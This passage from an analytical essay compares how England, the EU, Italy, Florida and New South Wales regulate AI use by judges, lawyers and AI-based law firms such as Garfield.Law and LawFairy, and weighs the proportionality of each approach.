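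The pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed, but the judiciary does not appear to have published error rates or checking times. Birss, an enthusiast describing his own work, called the consistency check "remarkably effective". Rozenberg notes that Birss is thought to be the first senior judge to have put an AI-generated paragraph in a judgment, before any guidance existed.

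The time judges spend checking AI summaries limits how much time the summaries can save. A judge might need three hours to read the papers in a case and another hour to write an account of each side's arguments. If AI writes that account in a minute and the judge checks it in 20 minutes, the judge saves about 40 minutes out of four hours, or about a sixth. The three hours of reading remain because the guidance requires the judge to read the papers. If a pilot found much larger savings from summaries, the first question would be whether the judges were still doing that reading.

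Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor as Master of the Rolls, put the duty less strictly in his speech *What a Difference a Year Makes* (2025). He said that a summary does not excuse anyone from reading an "important" document, which leaves room to skip an unimportant one. Judges have always skimmed some papers, and a summary may be better than skimming. But a judge who relies on summaries to decide which documents are important may never open one that has been misdescribed.

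The government's plans go further than the guidance. In June the Ministry of Justice said it would pilot AI assistants for Crown Court judges, to analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial, Scottish Legal News reported. The guidance advises against using AI for legal research, although, as with the Cypriot guide, that warning applies less to a tool that links its answers to official judgments. The ministry announced its plan four months before the position statement, so the pilot will be an early test of whether the steering group can refuse something the government wants.

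HMCTS has its own plan for court staff, *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026), in which it promises to use AI only where it is "appropriate, safe and properly controlled" and to support staff without replacing them.

### A judge who disclosed his use of AI

In August 2025 a tax judge, Christopher McNall, ended his First-tier Tribunal decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* by explaining how he had used AI. The case concerned eleven appeals over capital gains tax and offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over more documents. McNall ordered HMRC to search again and disclose most of what they had asked for, but not its internal papers or its exchanges with foreign tax authorities.

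McNall used the judiciary's private version of Copilot "principally" to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI. He thought the case suited AI because it was a procedural dispute that he could decide on paper, without hearing evidence or judging anyone's honesty. He wrote that the evaluation of the arguments was entirely his own.

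Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK. The headline goes a little further than McNall, who described using AI to summarise documents, not to draft the ruling. He said he "principally" used it for this, but did not say what else he used it for or identify the paragraphs that began as summaries. These omissions matter little here, because both sides had lawyers who could compare his account of their arguments with what they had written.

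McNall also cited a test from the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from his tribunal. Under this test, a fair reading of a decision must make it clear that "the judge has brought their own independent judgment to bear". This gives appeal courts some control over judges' use of AI without any new rule. Appeal judges would notice if a judge had pasted in a draft that ignored half the case, but probably not if the judge had approved a good draft without scrutiny.

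### The case for and against self-regulation

The judiciary can change its own guidance quickly, but formal rules take much longer. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, recalls recommending in 2016 that a committee be set up to write rules for online courts. Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation until 2022, and by May 2026 the committee had still not issued any final rules.

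Rules made quickly can also have lasting flaws. In 2015 the courts adopted a temporary practice direction for a new electronic filing system, which Birss later said was "drafted in a hurry". It stayed in force for almost ten years, and nobody corrected its drafting errors until 2025. The judiciary has done better with AI so far, revising its guidance twice in two years.

Self-regulation also protects judges' independence from the government, which is a party to every tax appeal and most criminal trials. If a regulator answerable to ministers policed judges' use of AI, it could have investigated McNall just after he ruled against HMRC. But the protection is only partial, because judges depend on the Ministry of Justice and HMCTS for their tools. A judge's clerk needs an HMCTS manager's approval to use AI on a laptop supplied by either body. It helps that a judge chairs the steering group,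 and this is better than the arrangement in Italy, where the justice ministry authorises the courts' AI.

Briggs's main objection concerns who should decide how far the courts use AI. He accepts that AI can help with peripheral parts of a case, but argues that whether it should replace judges is a "democratic question" for the public, who pay for the courts. He also complains that the groups that supervised the courts' move to digital systems worked in private, when rule-making should be public. Judges have their own interests in the decision, since they may want to protect their jobs or reduce their workload.

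Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small claims, because a chatbot can draft one in seconds, far less time than a judge needs to read it. He doubts that AI summaries and similar help will save judges enough time, so pressure will build to let AI decide some cases. Judges could then relax their own rules without a vote in Parliament.

Briggs guesses that most people would let a machine decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but not one that threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or solvency. If he is right, the position statement's ban is too broad for the smallest claims. Someone waiting a year for £40 might well prefer an automated decision next week, with a right to go to a human judge afterwards. Vos has asked when people should be able to consent to a machine's decision, but insists that human judges be central to final decisions affecting people's lives (New Law Journal's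 *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026)). Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, is firmer. He accepts AI summaries but opposes replacing the judge in any type of case (Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

The judiciary says that AI will support judges and not replace them, and that it will keep its approach under review. This does not settle who may change the rule later. Parliament could pass a short statute that reserves decisions to human judges, with any exceptions it chooses, and leaves the choice of tools and the detailed guidance to the judiciary. Under such a statute, judges could not give up the principle by themselves, and ministers would gain no power over individual cases.

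### Whether to tell the parties

Judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance applies this to their use of AI. The judiciary justifies this by saying that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name, however they prepared it. Lawyers who use AI responsibly do not normally have to mention it either. The judiciary publishes its guidance so that the public can see the rules, but this does not tell the parties whether or how the judge used AI in their case.

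This is a good answer for a consistency check on a finished judgment, but a weaker one for summaries. If a summary misstates an argument, the mistake will probably show up in the judgment and the party can appeal. But judges need not discuss every point a party makes. When a judgment omits one, the party cannot tell whether the judge found it weak or never saw it because the summary left it out. Knowing that the judge used a summary would give the party a reason to ask.

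Disclosure might also lead losing parties to appeal simply because a judge had used AI, and judges might give up useful checks to avoid the trouble. A proportionate rule would require disclosure only when AI had summarised or analysed the parties' material before the judge decided, and one sentence in the judgment would be enough. Briggs wants "complete transparency" about how far AI assists judges, and asks whether they should have to disclose its use in drafting.

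Another option is to log judges' use of AI automatically, as Brazil does. Under a 2025 regulation that Briggs describes, Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use. English judges may use only approved tools, so a similar log should be easy to keep. An appeal court could then consult it if a party had a serious reason to think that the judge had not read the papers.

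## Law firms that deliver their services by AI

English judges still decide cases themselves, but software can already do most of the work of bringing a small claim to court. The SRA authorised the first law firm built around AI in 2025, after examining it for eight months, and has since authorised others. People who want lighter rules argue that lawyers cost too much for most disputes, which is a good reason to let AI firms into the market, but the SRA has done so without relaxing its rules. The larger gap in protection is for people who use AI legal services that no legal regulator supervises.

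### Reserved legal activities

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of work in England and Wales to authorised people and firms: appearing in court for someone else, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents that transfer land, preparing the papers for probate (the authority to deal with a dead person's estate), acting as a notary, and administering oaths. Doing this work for others without authorisation or an exemption is a crime.

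Anyone may do the rest, including drafting most contracts, writing letters demanding payment and giving most kinds of legal advice. Immigration advice is an exception because a separate law restricts who may give it.

Whether a company needs authorisation depends on the type of legal task, not on how much harm a mistake could do. It needs authorisation to run a £200 court claim for a client, but anyone may charge a tenant for advice on an eviction notice.

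A firm applying to the SRA must have qualified lawyers who are responsible for its work, SRA-approved compliance officers, and insurance. If non-lawyers will own or help manage it, it needs a licence as an alternative business structure. A website that gives renters free legal advice has applied for one, according to Hilborne's *Platform eyes ABS licence in bid to plug advice gap for renters* (2026).

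The SRA normally approves a firm and its people but not its software, so an authorised firm can start using a chatbot without asking permission. For the first AI firm, however, the SRA also examined the software.

### How Garfield recovers a debt

Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its founders are Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The SRA announced Garfield.Law's authorisation on 6 May 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. Young chose debt claims because his brother-in-law, a plumber, found suing over unpaid bills too expensive and usually wrote them off.

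Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how a claim proceeds:

1. The client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks for problems, such as a debt too old to sue over, and looks at company records to see whether the debtor can pay.
2. Garfield offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The client checks the facts in the formal letter, which tells the debtor that Garfield is an AI system.
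3. Garfield reads the debtor's reply, asks the client about any reasons given for not paying, and drafts a response.
4. If the debtor still does not pay, Garfield can issue a claim and apply for judgment if the debtor ignores it.
5. If the debtor defends the claim, Garfield responds and prepares the documents and written argument for trial.

Garfield's client must approve every step, and a person must make the oral arguments. Once the claim is in court, Garfield charges the small fixed costs that the rules allow for such cases.

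The SRA also wanted assurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It required closer oversight of claims during the launch and barred Garfield from proposing case law. The ban on case law removes most of the risk of fabricated citations. It has little effect on clients in an ordinary debt claim, which usually depends on whether the customer ordered the work and paid for it. But a client whose opponent raises a legal defence may need case law to answer it, and might then use an ordinary chatbot.

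The client's approval is a limited safeguard because a plumber, for example, can confirm that the invoice was for £900 but probably can't tell whether the letter misstates the law or the claim form leaves something out. Only the firm's own lawyers can catch those errors. Young told the Law Gazette at the launch that he was checking every output himself, but planned to check only a sample later, with more attention to riskier claims.

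Sampling can miss rare errors. If six claims in 600 had a serious mistake, a random check of 60 would miss all six slightly more than half the time. But if a solicitor at £200 an hour spent five minutes on each £7.50 letter, each check would cost about £17, so the firm could not keep its present price if a solicitor had to read everything. Sampling is a reasonable compromise for letters, which the client can correct later, but claims should be checked at a higher rate because filing one has more lasting effects.

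Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance. A client who loses money through a careless error can claim against the firm without having to show whether the fault was in the firm's own software or the underlying language model. It would be up to the firm to recover the money from the model's supplier.

### Garfield's first trial

In June 2026 Garfield won its first trial, a freelance consultant's £7,000 claim against a hospitality business. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Garfield drafted the letters, managed the exchange of documents and prepared four witness statements. The business had solicitors and a barrister. Garfield also hired a barrister, who questioned the witnesses and argued the case at the three-hour hearing. The court awarded the full sum and dismissed the business's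 counterclaim.

The consultant paid about £400 in AI fees, and the barrister may have cost extra. One win is poor evidence of how good the system is, because she may have had the better case. The win does show that Garfield's preparation was good enough for a barrister to use against a conventional law firm.

The firm reports that it has handled over 600 claims and recovered nearly £500,000, or less than £850 a claim on average. These totals suggest that it serves people whose claims are so small that few would pay a solicitor to pursue them.

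The four witness statements could become a problem, because a client whose statement Garfield wrote might be unable to sign the declaration that the Civil Justice Council has recommended. The effect depends largely on whether the new rule covers small claims, where the ordinary rules on evidence mostly do not apply. If it does, and these clients cannot disclose their use of the software instead of signing, the rule will block part of a service that the SRA has approved.

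### LawFairy and its founder's warning

LawFairy (2026) announced in February that the SRA had authorised it, making it the second technology-only firm to be authorised. Unlike Garfield, it applies immigration law as a series of fixed rules, coded by its founder Raj Panasar, a former partner at Hogan Lovells, so the same facts always produce the same result. According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, a client pays £149 for a report on whether they qualify for a visa, settlement or citizenship. The firm plans to refer clients who want further advice to other law firms. Rose (2026) reported in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that the first consumer to complete a case was a Swiss national who obtained a UK visa.

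Panasar said the SRA's main concern eased once it understood that the rules were built into the system and that anyone could trace a decision. He maintains that the software needs no ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others have tested it thousands of times.

That is plausible for rules with clear thresholds, such as a minimum salary, but less so for tests that call for judgment, such as whether a marriage is genuine. Consistency also means that a wrongly coded rule gives every affected client the same wrong answer until someone notices. The system still depends on the facts that users enter. According to the Law Gazette, LawFairy uses generative AI for its interface, so a misunderstanding there could still lead to a wrong result.

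In October 2026 Panasar warned that ordinary firms' use of generative AI was a "systemic risk" to the legal sector (Legal Futures, *Generative AI a “systemic risk” to legal sector*, 2026). Panasar argued that partners learn to spot a trainee's weak memo from thin citations, hesitant reasoning or clumsy drafting, but a language model's text lacks those signs because it is just as fluent when it is wrong. Panasar compared the result to spear phishing, in which fraudsters send convincing messages to chosen targets and rely on some of them being fooled. Most lawyers will catch a given error, but across enough documents some will miss one.

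Panasar sells a rival technology, so he has a commercial interest in this warning. But the argument is sound, and the fabricated citations in court support it. It applies most strongly to errors that a quick search will not reveal, such as citing a real case that does not support the point. Although Panasar did not give this reason, the word "systemic" fits because many firms rely on the same few models and could all make the same mistake at once, whereas careless trainees at different firms make different mistakes.

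The warning also exposes an inconsistency. Garfield is not allowed to suggest case law, even though the SRA studied it for eight months, while a traditional firm may use a general chatbot for case law without telling the SRA. The SRA can justify the difference because solicitors in traditional firms are supposed to check each citation, but the lawyers in Ayinde and Al-Haroun did not.

### The AI firms that followed

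Newer firms keep more lawyers involved. Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026, uses AI for first drafts, and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reports that the firm charges a fixed price of at least £795 for a letter before action with a half-hour call, and £12,265 plus the barrister's fee and other costs for a typical mid-sized case that goes to trial. Conclusive Legal's cases are larger than Garfield's, so the two firms' prices are not directly comparable, but the solicitor's time probably accounts for much of the gap between £795 and Garfield's £7.50.

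Conclusive's founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, said that limiting the AI to trusted sources left "no room" for hallucinations. Tests by Magesh and colleagues suggest that research tools that search legal databases can still hallucinate. Fitzgerald also said the AI had found 151 of 152 problems planted in a document, but that figure doesn't show how often the system reports problems that don't exist.

Investors expect the market to grow. Alecto, which handles property sales, raised £15 million and wants to lead the UK market for property legal services in 2027, according to Rose's *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding* (2026).

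The SRA allows firms that rely mainly on software only in "narrow, standardised areas of law", according to an officer of the International Bar Association's technology committee quoted in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). This makes sense as a risk-based rule. In a standardised area, the regulator can test most of the situations the system will handle, and the loss from a mistake over a small debt is usually manageable.

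### The case for lighter rules

The Legal Services Board estimated in 2020 that 3.6 million adults in England and Wales have an unmet legal need involving a dispute each year. The survey behind that figure predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether chatbots have since reduced the number. Small businesses have unmet legal needs too. Fitzgerald said owners give up valid claims because they think they cannot afford a lawyer and fear open-ended fees.

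If a rule makes legal help more expensive, some people will get none. A solicitor would cost too much for someone with an £800 debt to collect, so the fair comparison is between Garfield and writing off the debt. A service that is sometimes wrong may still be much better than nothing.

People are also already using AI for legal problems. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) reports that an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used it to bring a successful claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter. Newspapers are more likely to report such wins than failed claims, and a doctoral student is probably better than most people at checking an argument. But strict rules for law firms would not have stopped him, or anyone else, from using a chatbot. They could push people towards general chatbots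 by making the regulated alternatives more expensive.

The government has backed unregulated services. In its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, it gave four examples of companies that use AI to improve access to justice, and only LawFairy had SRA authorisation. The others were amicable, which helps couples divorce; Valla, which helps with employment disputes; and Contend, whose assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents. Rose (2026) reports in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* that amicable is setting up a regulated law firm. The Ministry of Justice is also giving £3.6 million to LawtechUK, a programme that supports legal technology companies, to run until March 2029.

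This argument supports making authorisation cheap and simple more than abolishing any particular rule. Garfield charges £2 for a letter under the existing rules, so those rules do not prevent low prices. The eight months of scrutiny may be a bigger obstacle, because a small company has to pay its staff while it waits. The SRA could publish the conditions it set for Garfield as a standard for later applicants to design for.

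### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, the UK government proposed the AI Growth Lab, a supervised trial scheme, or "sandbox", for products that current regulation hinders (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *AI Growth Lab*, 2025). The scheme would make "targeted regulatory modifications" with safeguards and monitoring.

In its January 2026 reply, the Law Society called for clearer guidance instead of new or looser rules. It asked whether solicitors must remove clients' names before using an AI platform, whether a lawyer must always oversee AI, and how solicitors may use AI in reserved work. It also asked whether the solicitor, the firm, the developer or the insurer is responsible for harmful advice. It wanted Parliament to oversee any change to the regulation of legal services.

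The SRA had already answered some of these questions in 2025, when it said that Garfield's named solicitors were responsible for its outputs. But a solicitor in an ordinary firm could not be sure how far the Garfield conditions were a guide to their own work.

Researchers at Responsible AI UK were more worried about the public. They said the government should never alter or suspend human rights, equality or consumer safety laws in the lab, and complained that the proposal gave little say to the people who would use the products.

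The government dealt separately with the idea of looser rules and the request for clarity. In May 2026 it promised a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* says the bill would allow AI sandboxes across several sectors where existing rules slow innovation. Departments would also gain powers to revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated or burdensome, according to Bacudo's *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (2026).

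In June the UK government launched a lab that only gives advice, starting with legal services. The government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* states that "legal and regulatory requirements will remain the same" and that taking part does not amount to approval. The SRA, the Legal Services Board, the regulator for licensed conveyancers and the data protection regulator jointly advise companies. According to the SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* (2026), applications were open to unregulated providers and closed on 27 September. The government does not appear to have announced which applicants were accepted.

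The Legal Services Board gives the example of a conveyancing firm testing a tool that flags problems in property sale documents. The firm is working on showing users why the tool flagged each problem. This kind of help is useful to a company that does not know what the rules require, but not to one whose product the rules forbid.

The Law Society has therefore got most of what it asked for so far, although legal technology companies also wanted clearer guidance. After the tests, the board and the regulators it oversees will consider whether any rules should change. The hardest choice may be whether to keep the rule that a solicitor is accountable for reserved work done by software. Relaxing it would remove the protection that Garfield's clients most need, and Garfield's prices suggest there is little to gain from doing so.

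### The Law Society's guidance

On 21 October 2026 the Law Society published a practice note that answers several questions the Society itself had raised. Practice notes set out the Society's view of good practice. They do not bind solicitors, but a solicitor who follows one will find it easier to justify their conduct to the SRA.

Whether solicitors need a client's consent depends on what happens to the client's information. According to Rose's *Law Society* (2026), they may not need to disclose that they use AI for internal administration. If they use a secure system that does not train on client data, they should be open about it but probably do not need informed consent. They will probably need specific consent for any use that could breach confidentiality, such as training an AI model on a client's documents. Clients who deal directly with an AI system, or get advice from one, should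 understand where the firm uses it.

The new version is more lenient than the Law Society's earlier position. The Society's *Lawtech and ethics principles report* (2021) put clients at the centre of legal technology, and Legal Futures' *Law Society* reported that the Society expected firms to ask for consent before using AI. The new version is also more proportionate, since clients gain little from being asked to consent to tools such as spelling checkers.

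As in Florida, solicitors who charge by the hour may not bill for hours that AI saved. If AI cuts a contract review from eight hours to 90 minutes, including the time spent running the tool and checking its output, a solicitor who charges £250 an hour may bill £375, not £2,000. The client must agree in advance to any separate charge for the technology.

The rule on hours does not stop a firm from charging a fixed fee of £1,500 for the same review and keeping most of the saving. That is not necessarily unfair, because the client knows the price beforehand and can compare it with other firms' prices. But competition, not the guidance, will then determine how much of the saving reaches clients.

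Solicitors remain accountable for work that AI produces, and the Law Society wants them to match their oversight to the risk, with closer oversight of AI agents. Much like the Florida Bar, it suggests treating AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work. The comparison is sensible but limited, as Panasar's warning shows. AI output lacks the usual signs of a weak trainee memo, so a solicitor has to check the sources even when nothing looks wrong.

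The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, said in July that a lawyer could be negligent for failing to use AI. The Law Society replied that this depends on whether a reasonable professional would have used AI for the task, and that neither it nor the SRA has any guidance requiring lawyers to use AI.

### The change to the competence statement

The SRA's statement of solicitor competence sets out what solicitors must be able to do. The qualifying exam tests new solicitors against it, and those already in practice must make sure they still meet it. The current version dates from 2015. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) describes changes that the SRA proposed on 8 October:

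- Solicitors would keep their knowledge up to date with technology, including AI.
- When they do legal research, they would check AI output against primary sources, such as statutes and judgments.
- They would make appropriate use of technology in drafting.
- Those who supervise others would also oversee the use of technology.

The duty to check primary sources is the most useful change. A lawyer who opens the judgment will find out whether the case is real and whether it supports the argument. Solicitors already owe this duty in substance, but writing it into the statement lets examiners test it before anyone qualifies. The other changes are vaguer. Panasar wants lawyers to learn how language models work, but a duty to take account of "developments in technology" could require that or much less, such as attending a one-hour webinar.

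### Whether strict rules protect lawyers

Critics of strict rules suspect that lawyers want to keep out competitors. Nobody appears to have measured how far self-interest explains lawyers' views on AI, so the evidence is indirect. Half the respondents to a Thomson Reuters survey saw AI's effect on the unauthorised practice of law as a major threat. Europe's bars wanted strict rules for judges' AI tools but not for lawyers'. The Law Society wants to keep the current regulation of reserved work, which only its members and other authorised people may do.

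The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2016 that the legal services market did not work well for individuals and small businesses. But it mainly blamed the difficulty of comparing prices and quality, which is a different problem from rules that exclude competitors.

Other facts count against the charge. The Law Society did not ask for new restrictions on AI firms, and the SRA authorised Garfield and LawFairy. Law firms also stand to gain from the technology, and some use Garfield to take on small debt claims that they could not otherwise handle profitably. Most legal advice in England was never reserved to lawyers, so English lawyers have a smaller monopoly to defend than American lawyers.

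Even if lawyers supported the rules out of self-interest, that would not make the rules wrong. Lawyers say the rules protect clients, and one can test this by comparing the recourse a client has with and without the rules when something goes wrong.

| Protection | Authorised firm, such as Garfield | Unregulated service, such as Contend |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Compulsory | Optional |
| Complaints to the Legal Ombudsman | Yes, for individuals and the smallest businesses | No |
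| Compensation fund if someone steals a client's money | Yes, in some cases | No |
| A named lawyer whom a regulator can discipline | Yes | No |
| Right to sue for careless work | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an employee asks an AI service when they must file an unfair dismissal claim worth £10,000. The service gives the wrong date, and the tribunal refuses to hear the claim. If an authorised firm ran the service, the employee could complain to the ombudsman for free, and the firm's insurer would probably pay. If an unregulated company ran it, the employee would have to sue the company, which might have no insurance and little money. An employee who used the service because they could not afford a solicitor probably could not afford one to sue the company either.

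The consumer protection argument is therefore strong, but it supports insurance and a complaints scheme more than it supports reserving more work to lawyers. Parliament could require any company that sells AI legal help to have both, without requiring a solicitor to check each answer. This would raise prices a little, and some small companies might close. But amicable and the renters' website are seeking regulated status, which suggests that other companies could meet these requirements.

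Such a rule would be hardest to apply to general chatbots, which answer legal questions among many others and are often free. Their makers are unlikely to insure every answer and might make the chatbots refuse legal questions instead, which would hurt people with nowhere else to go. A lighter duty would suit chatbots better. When a question concerns losing a home, a job or the right to stay in the country, they would have to warn the user about deadlines and direct them to free advice.

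## The same tasks under each set of rules

The EU AI Act is clearly stricter than the English rules on only one of six common tasks, which range from searching case law to collecting a debt. That task is a judge editing a decision that AI drafted, and the part of the Act that covers it will not apply until December 2027. The English rules are stricter on most of the others. The Act mainly regulates systems made for courts, while England regulates the people who sign documents and decide cases.

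### Six tasks compared

Italics mark requirements that are proposed or not yet in force. The EU column covers only the AI Act. Lawyers in EU countries also have national duties, such as those in the Italian column.

| Task | Florida | New South Wales | EU AI Act | Italy | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer searches case law | Check the results; the signer vouches that cited cases exist | If AI helped with the submissions, confirm every citation without relying on AI alone | No specific duty | Tell the client; AI only in support | Check every authority, with or without AI |
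| A lawyer drafts a skeleton argument | Allowed; the signer vouches for the cases; no AI declaration | Allowed; confirm the citations in the document | No specific duty | Tell the client; the lawyer's own work must prevail | Allowed; the lawyer is responsible; no AI declaration |
| AI shapes a witness statement | No AI rule; ordinary duties not to offer false evidence | Banned; the statement must disclose that AI did not write it | No specific duty | No AI rule for witnesses | The witness's own words where practicable; *proposed: the witness declares that AI did not shape the substance* |
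| A judge searches case law | General duties of judicial conduct | Allowed with care | *From December 2027: heavy duties if the tool interprets the law or matches precedents to the facts* | The judge decides the law; the ministry authorises the tool | Approved tools only; not recommended for finding new law |
| A judge edits an AI draft decision | General duties of judicial conduct | Advised against | *From December 2027: the maker tests, documents and registers the tool; the court oversees it and assesses its effect on rights* | Allowed if the judge really decides; the ministry authorises the tool | The judge's own reasoning must decide; the judge verifies and approves; approved tools only |
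| An AI-based firm pursues a debt | Lawyer-owned firm; AI may not negotiate | A law practice runs the claim; no AI-written affidavits | Chatbots must make clear that they are machines | Tell the client; the lawyer's own work must prevail | SRA authorisation; named solicitors are responsible |

In New South Wales, a lawyer's duty to check references depends on which part of a product they use. The practice note, as the District Court of New South Wales reproduces it, exempts software that uses AI to search legislation, judgments and legal books. But its examples of generative AI include Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel, which also search those sources. A lawyer who opens judgments from a list of results probably has no new duty, but one who copies citations from an AI-written answer has to confirm each one. The duty also covers references to affidavits and transcripts, so the checks should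 catch misquoted witnesses as well as invented cases.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2024) issued guidelines for judges on the same day as the first version of the practice note. They advise judges not to use generative AI to write reasons, analyse evidence or proofread draft judgments. Sir Colin Birss's AI check of finished judgments for inconsistencies would go against this advice, although the EU's Article 6(3) filter would probably exempt it. The stricter position protects the secrecy of draft judgments, which could reveal a result early, but a secure system inside the court can also do this.

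The outcomes in the debt row depend as much on older law as on AI rules. Florida does not let non-lawyers own shares in law firms, so Garfield's co-founder, a physicist, could not co-own a Florida version. In New South Wales, a creditor seeking judgment against a debtor who never replied must normally file an affidavit of the amount due. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) applies the ban on AI-written affidavits to small debts. Software that only puts the figures into a fixed form should fall outside the ban, because it generates nothing new.

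Under the AI Act, a firm could send courts thousands of AI-written claims with few duties, but a court that used AI to decide those claims would face the heaviest duties. The firm would have more duties if its system scored how likely individual debtors were to pay, because Annex III also lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

### Duties on systems and duties on people

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the companies that make tools for courts and the courts that use them, while English rules place them on whoever signs the document or decides the case, whatever software they used. In its final report, the Civil Justice Council wants regulation of AI in court documents to start "with legal representatives and their professional regulators", according to Legal Futures. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* quotes a similar warning from the President of the King's Bench Division,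 who wanted lawyers to use AI within a framework that holds them to established professional standards.

The English approach of directing rules at people is the more common one. *AI Legal Ethics and Responsibilities Tracker* (Jones) collects guidance and orders on AI from bars and courts around the world, most of them addressed to lawyers, judges and litigants. Australian courts also direct their rules at people, but their requirements differ. *Artificial Intelligence* (UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, 2026) lists separate documents for Victoria, Queensland and the federal courts, and Queensland's practice direction concerns the accuracy of references in submissions.

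Duties on individual users work when the user can see the mistake. A solicitor can check whether a judgment exists, whichever tool suggested it. Such duties work badly for errors that show up only across many cases. If a summarising tool leaves an argument out of its summaries of 3% of files, a judge who uses it on 100 files a year will meet about three such summaries and may see no connection between them. A company that tests the tool on 2,000 files should find about 60 and can work out what the files have in common, such as handwritten pages.

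Duties that apply to an AI system fail where the harm depends on the user. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) point out in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* that whether a risk leads to harm depends on both a tool's design and how lawyers, judges and citizens use it. They also ask whether use by lawyers and citizens, which the AI Act leaves outside the high-risk class, really poses less risk. A lawyer's use in a contested case probably does, because others will test the result. But nobody tests a chatbot's answer to a citizen, and neither the EU's high-risk duties nor England's professional duties cover it.

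Each approach includes elements of the other. Birss's steering group must approve an AI tool before English judges use it, and EU courts will have to assign trained people to oversee their AI systems.

### Whether the EU is strict and the UK lenient

The EU–UK comparison differs for judges and lawyers, even when both use AI to draft. In the table, bold marks the stricter side on each of the five points, as if the AI Act's duties already applied.

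| Point | A judge edits an AI draft decision | A lawyer drafts a skeleton argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule binds | **EU:** the tool's maker and the court, against mainly the judge in England | **England:** the lawyer and the firm |
| What triggers it | **England:** any AI output in judicial work, against a tool whose stated purpose is judging | **England:** every authority cited, with or without AI |
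| What it requires | **EU:** testing, documents, logs and a rights assessment, as well as oversight | **England:** confirming that each case is real and supports the argument |
| Before or after the use | **Close:** both require steps before the first use | **England:** a check before filing |
| Penalty | **EU:** fines for the maker of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | **England:** discipline, costs, possibly contempt |

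The description "strict EU, lenient UK" therefore holds for the judge's drafting tool, but less firmly on timing, because England also requires an examination beforehand by someone other than the supplier. Until December 2027, however, the English limits are stricter in practice, even though they are not law.

For most of a judge's searches, England would be stricter than the EU. The European Commission's draft guidelines would leave ordinary search tools outside the high-risk duties, while English judges may use only approved tools and are advised not to use them to look for new law.

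It also fails for lawyers, but partly because the comparison sets one EU statute about AI against the whole of English professional law. A German or Italian lawyer who cites an invented case also breaks national rules. Comparing Italy with England is fairer, and neither is stricter overall. Italy's AI law demands more of lawyers but has no penalty of its own for them, while England demands less beforehand but can end the career of a lawyer who misuses AI.

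The AI Act applies to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, so a British company that supplies a judgment-drafting tool to courts in Dublin will have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Where the proportionality test comes from

Under the proportionality test, courts assess a rule's aim, suitability, necessity and overall balance in turn. In EU law, the principle is based on Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, under which EU action may not exceed what the treaties' objectives require. The Court of Justice developed these steps in its case law. It gives EU legislators wide discretion and normally strikes down their choices as disproportionate only if the choices are manifestly inappropriate, so such a challenge to the AI Act itself would be hard to win.

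Directive (EU) 2018/958 requires member states to assess proportionality before they restrict how people practise a regulated profession. Italy's limit on professionals' use of AI looks like such a restriction.

In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 requires the Legal Services Board and the regulators it oversees to have regard to the principle that regulation should be proportionate and "targeted only at cases in which action is needed". Their objectives under the Act include access to justice and competition as well as consumer protection. When the SRA considers a rule, it therefore has to weigh against it the people who could no longer afford legal help as a result.

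The 2007 Act does not bind the judges and committees who write court rules. They work instead to the Civil Procedure Rules' overriding objective, which is to deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council made a similar trade-off, aiming to cut costs through AI while maintaining confidence in the rule of law. If a court rule limits a human right, such as the right to a fair trial, English judges can apply the four steps the UK Supreme Court set out in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013), which are nearly the same as the Court of Justice's.

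Local Government Lawyer reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos described the council's final proposals as a "proportionate, risk-based approach" with "targeted safeguards". Because he chaired the council, his description needs testing, as do the stricter rules that others have asked for.

### A ban on AI in evidence

New South Wales comes closest to a full ban. The aim is legitimate, because a judge needs the witness's own account, and a ban partly achieves it. It stops honest witnesses from using AI to edit out their doubts, but courts will usually fail to detect witnesses who ignore it. A declaration has the same weakness, so the difficulty of detection is no reason to prefer one to the other.

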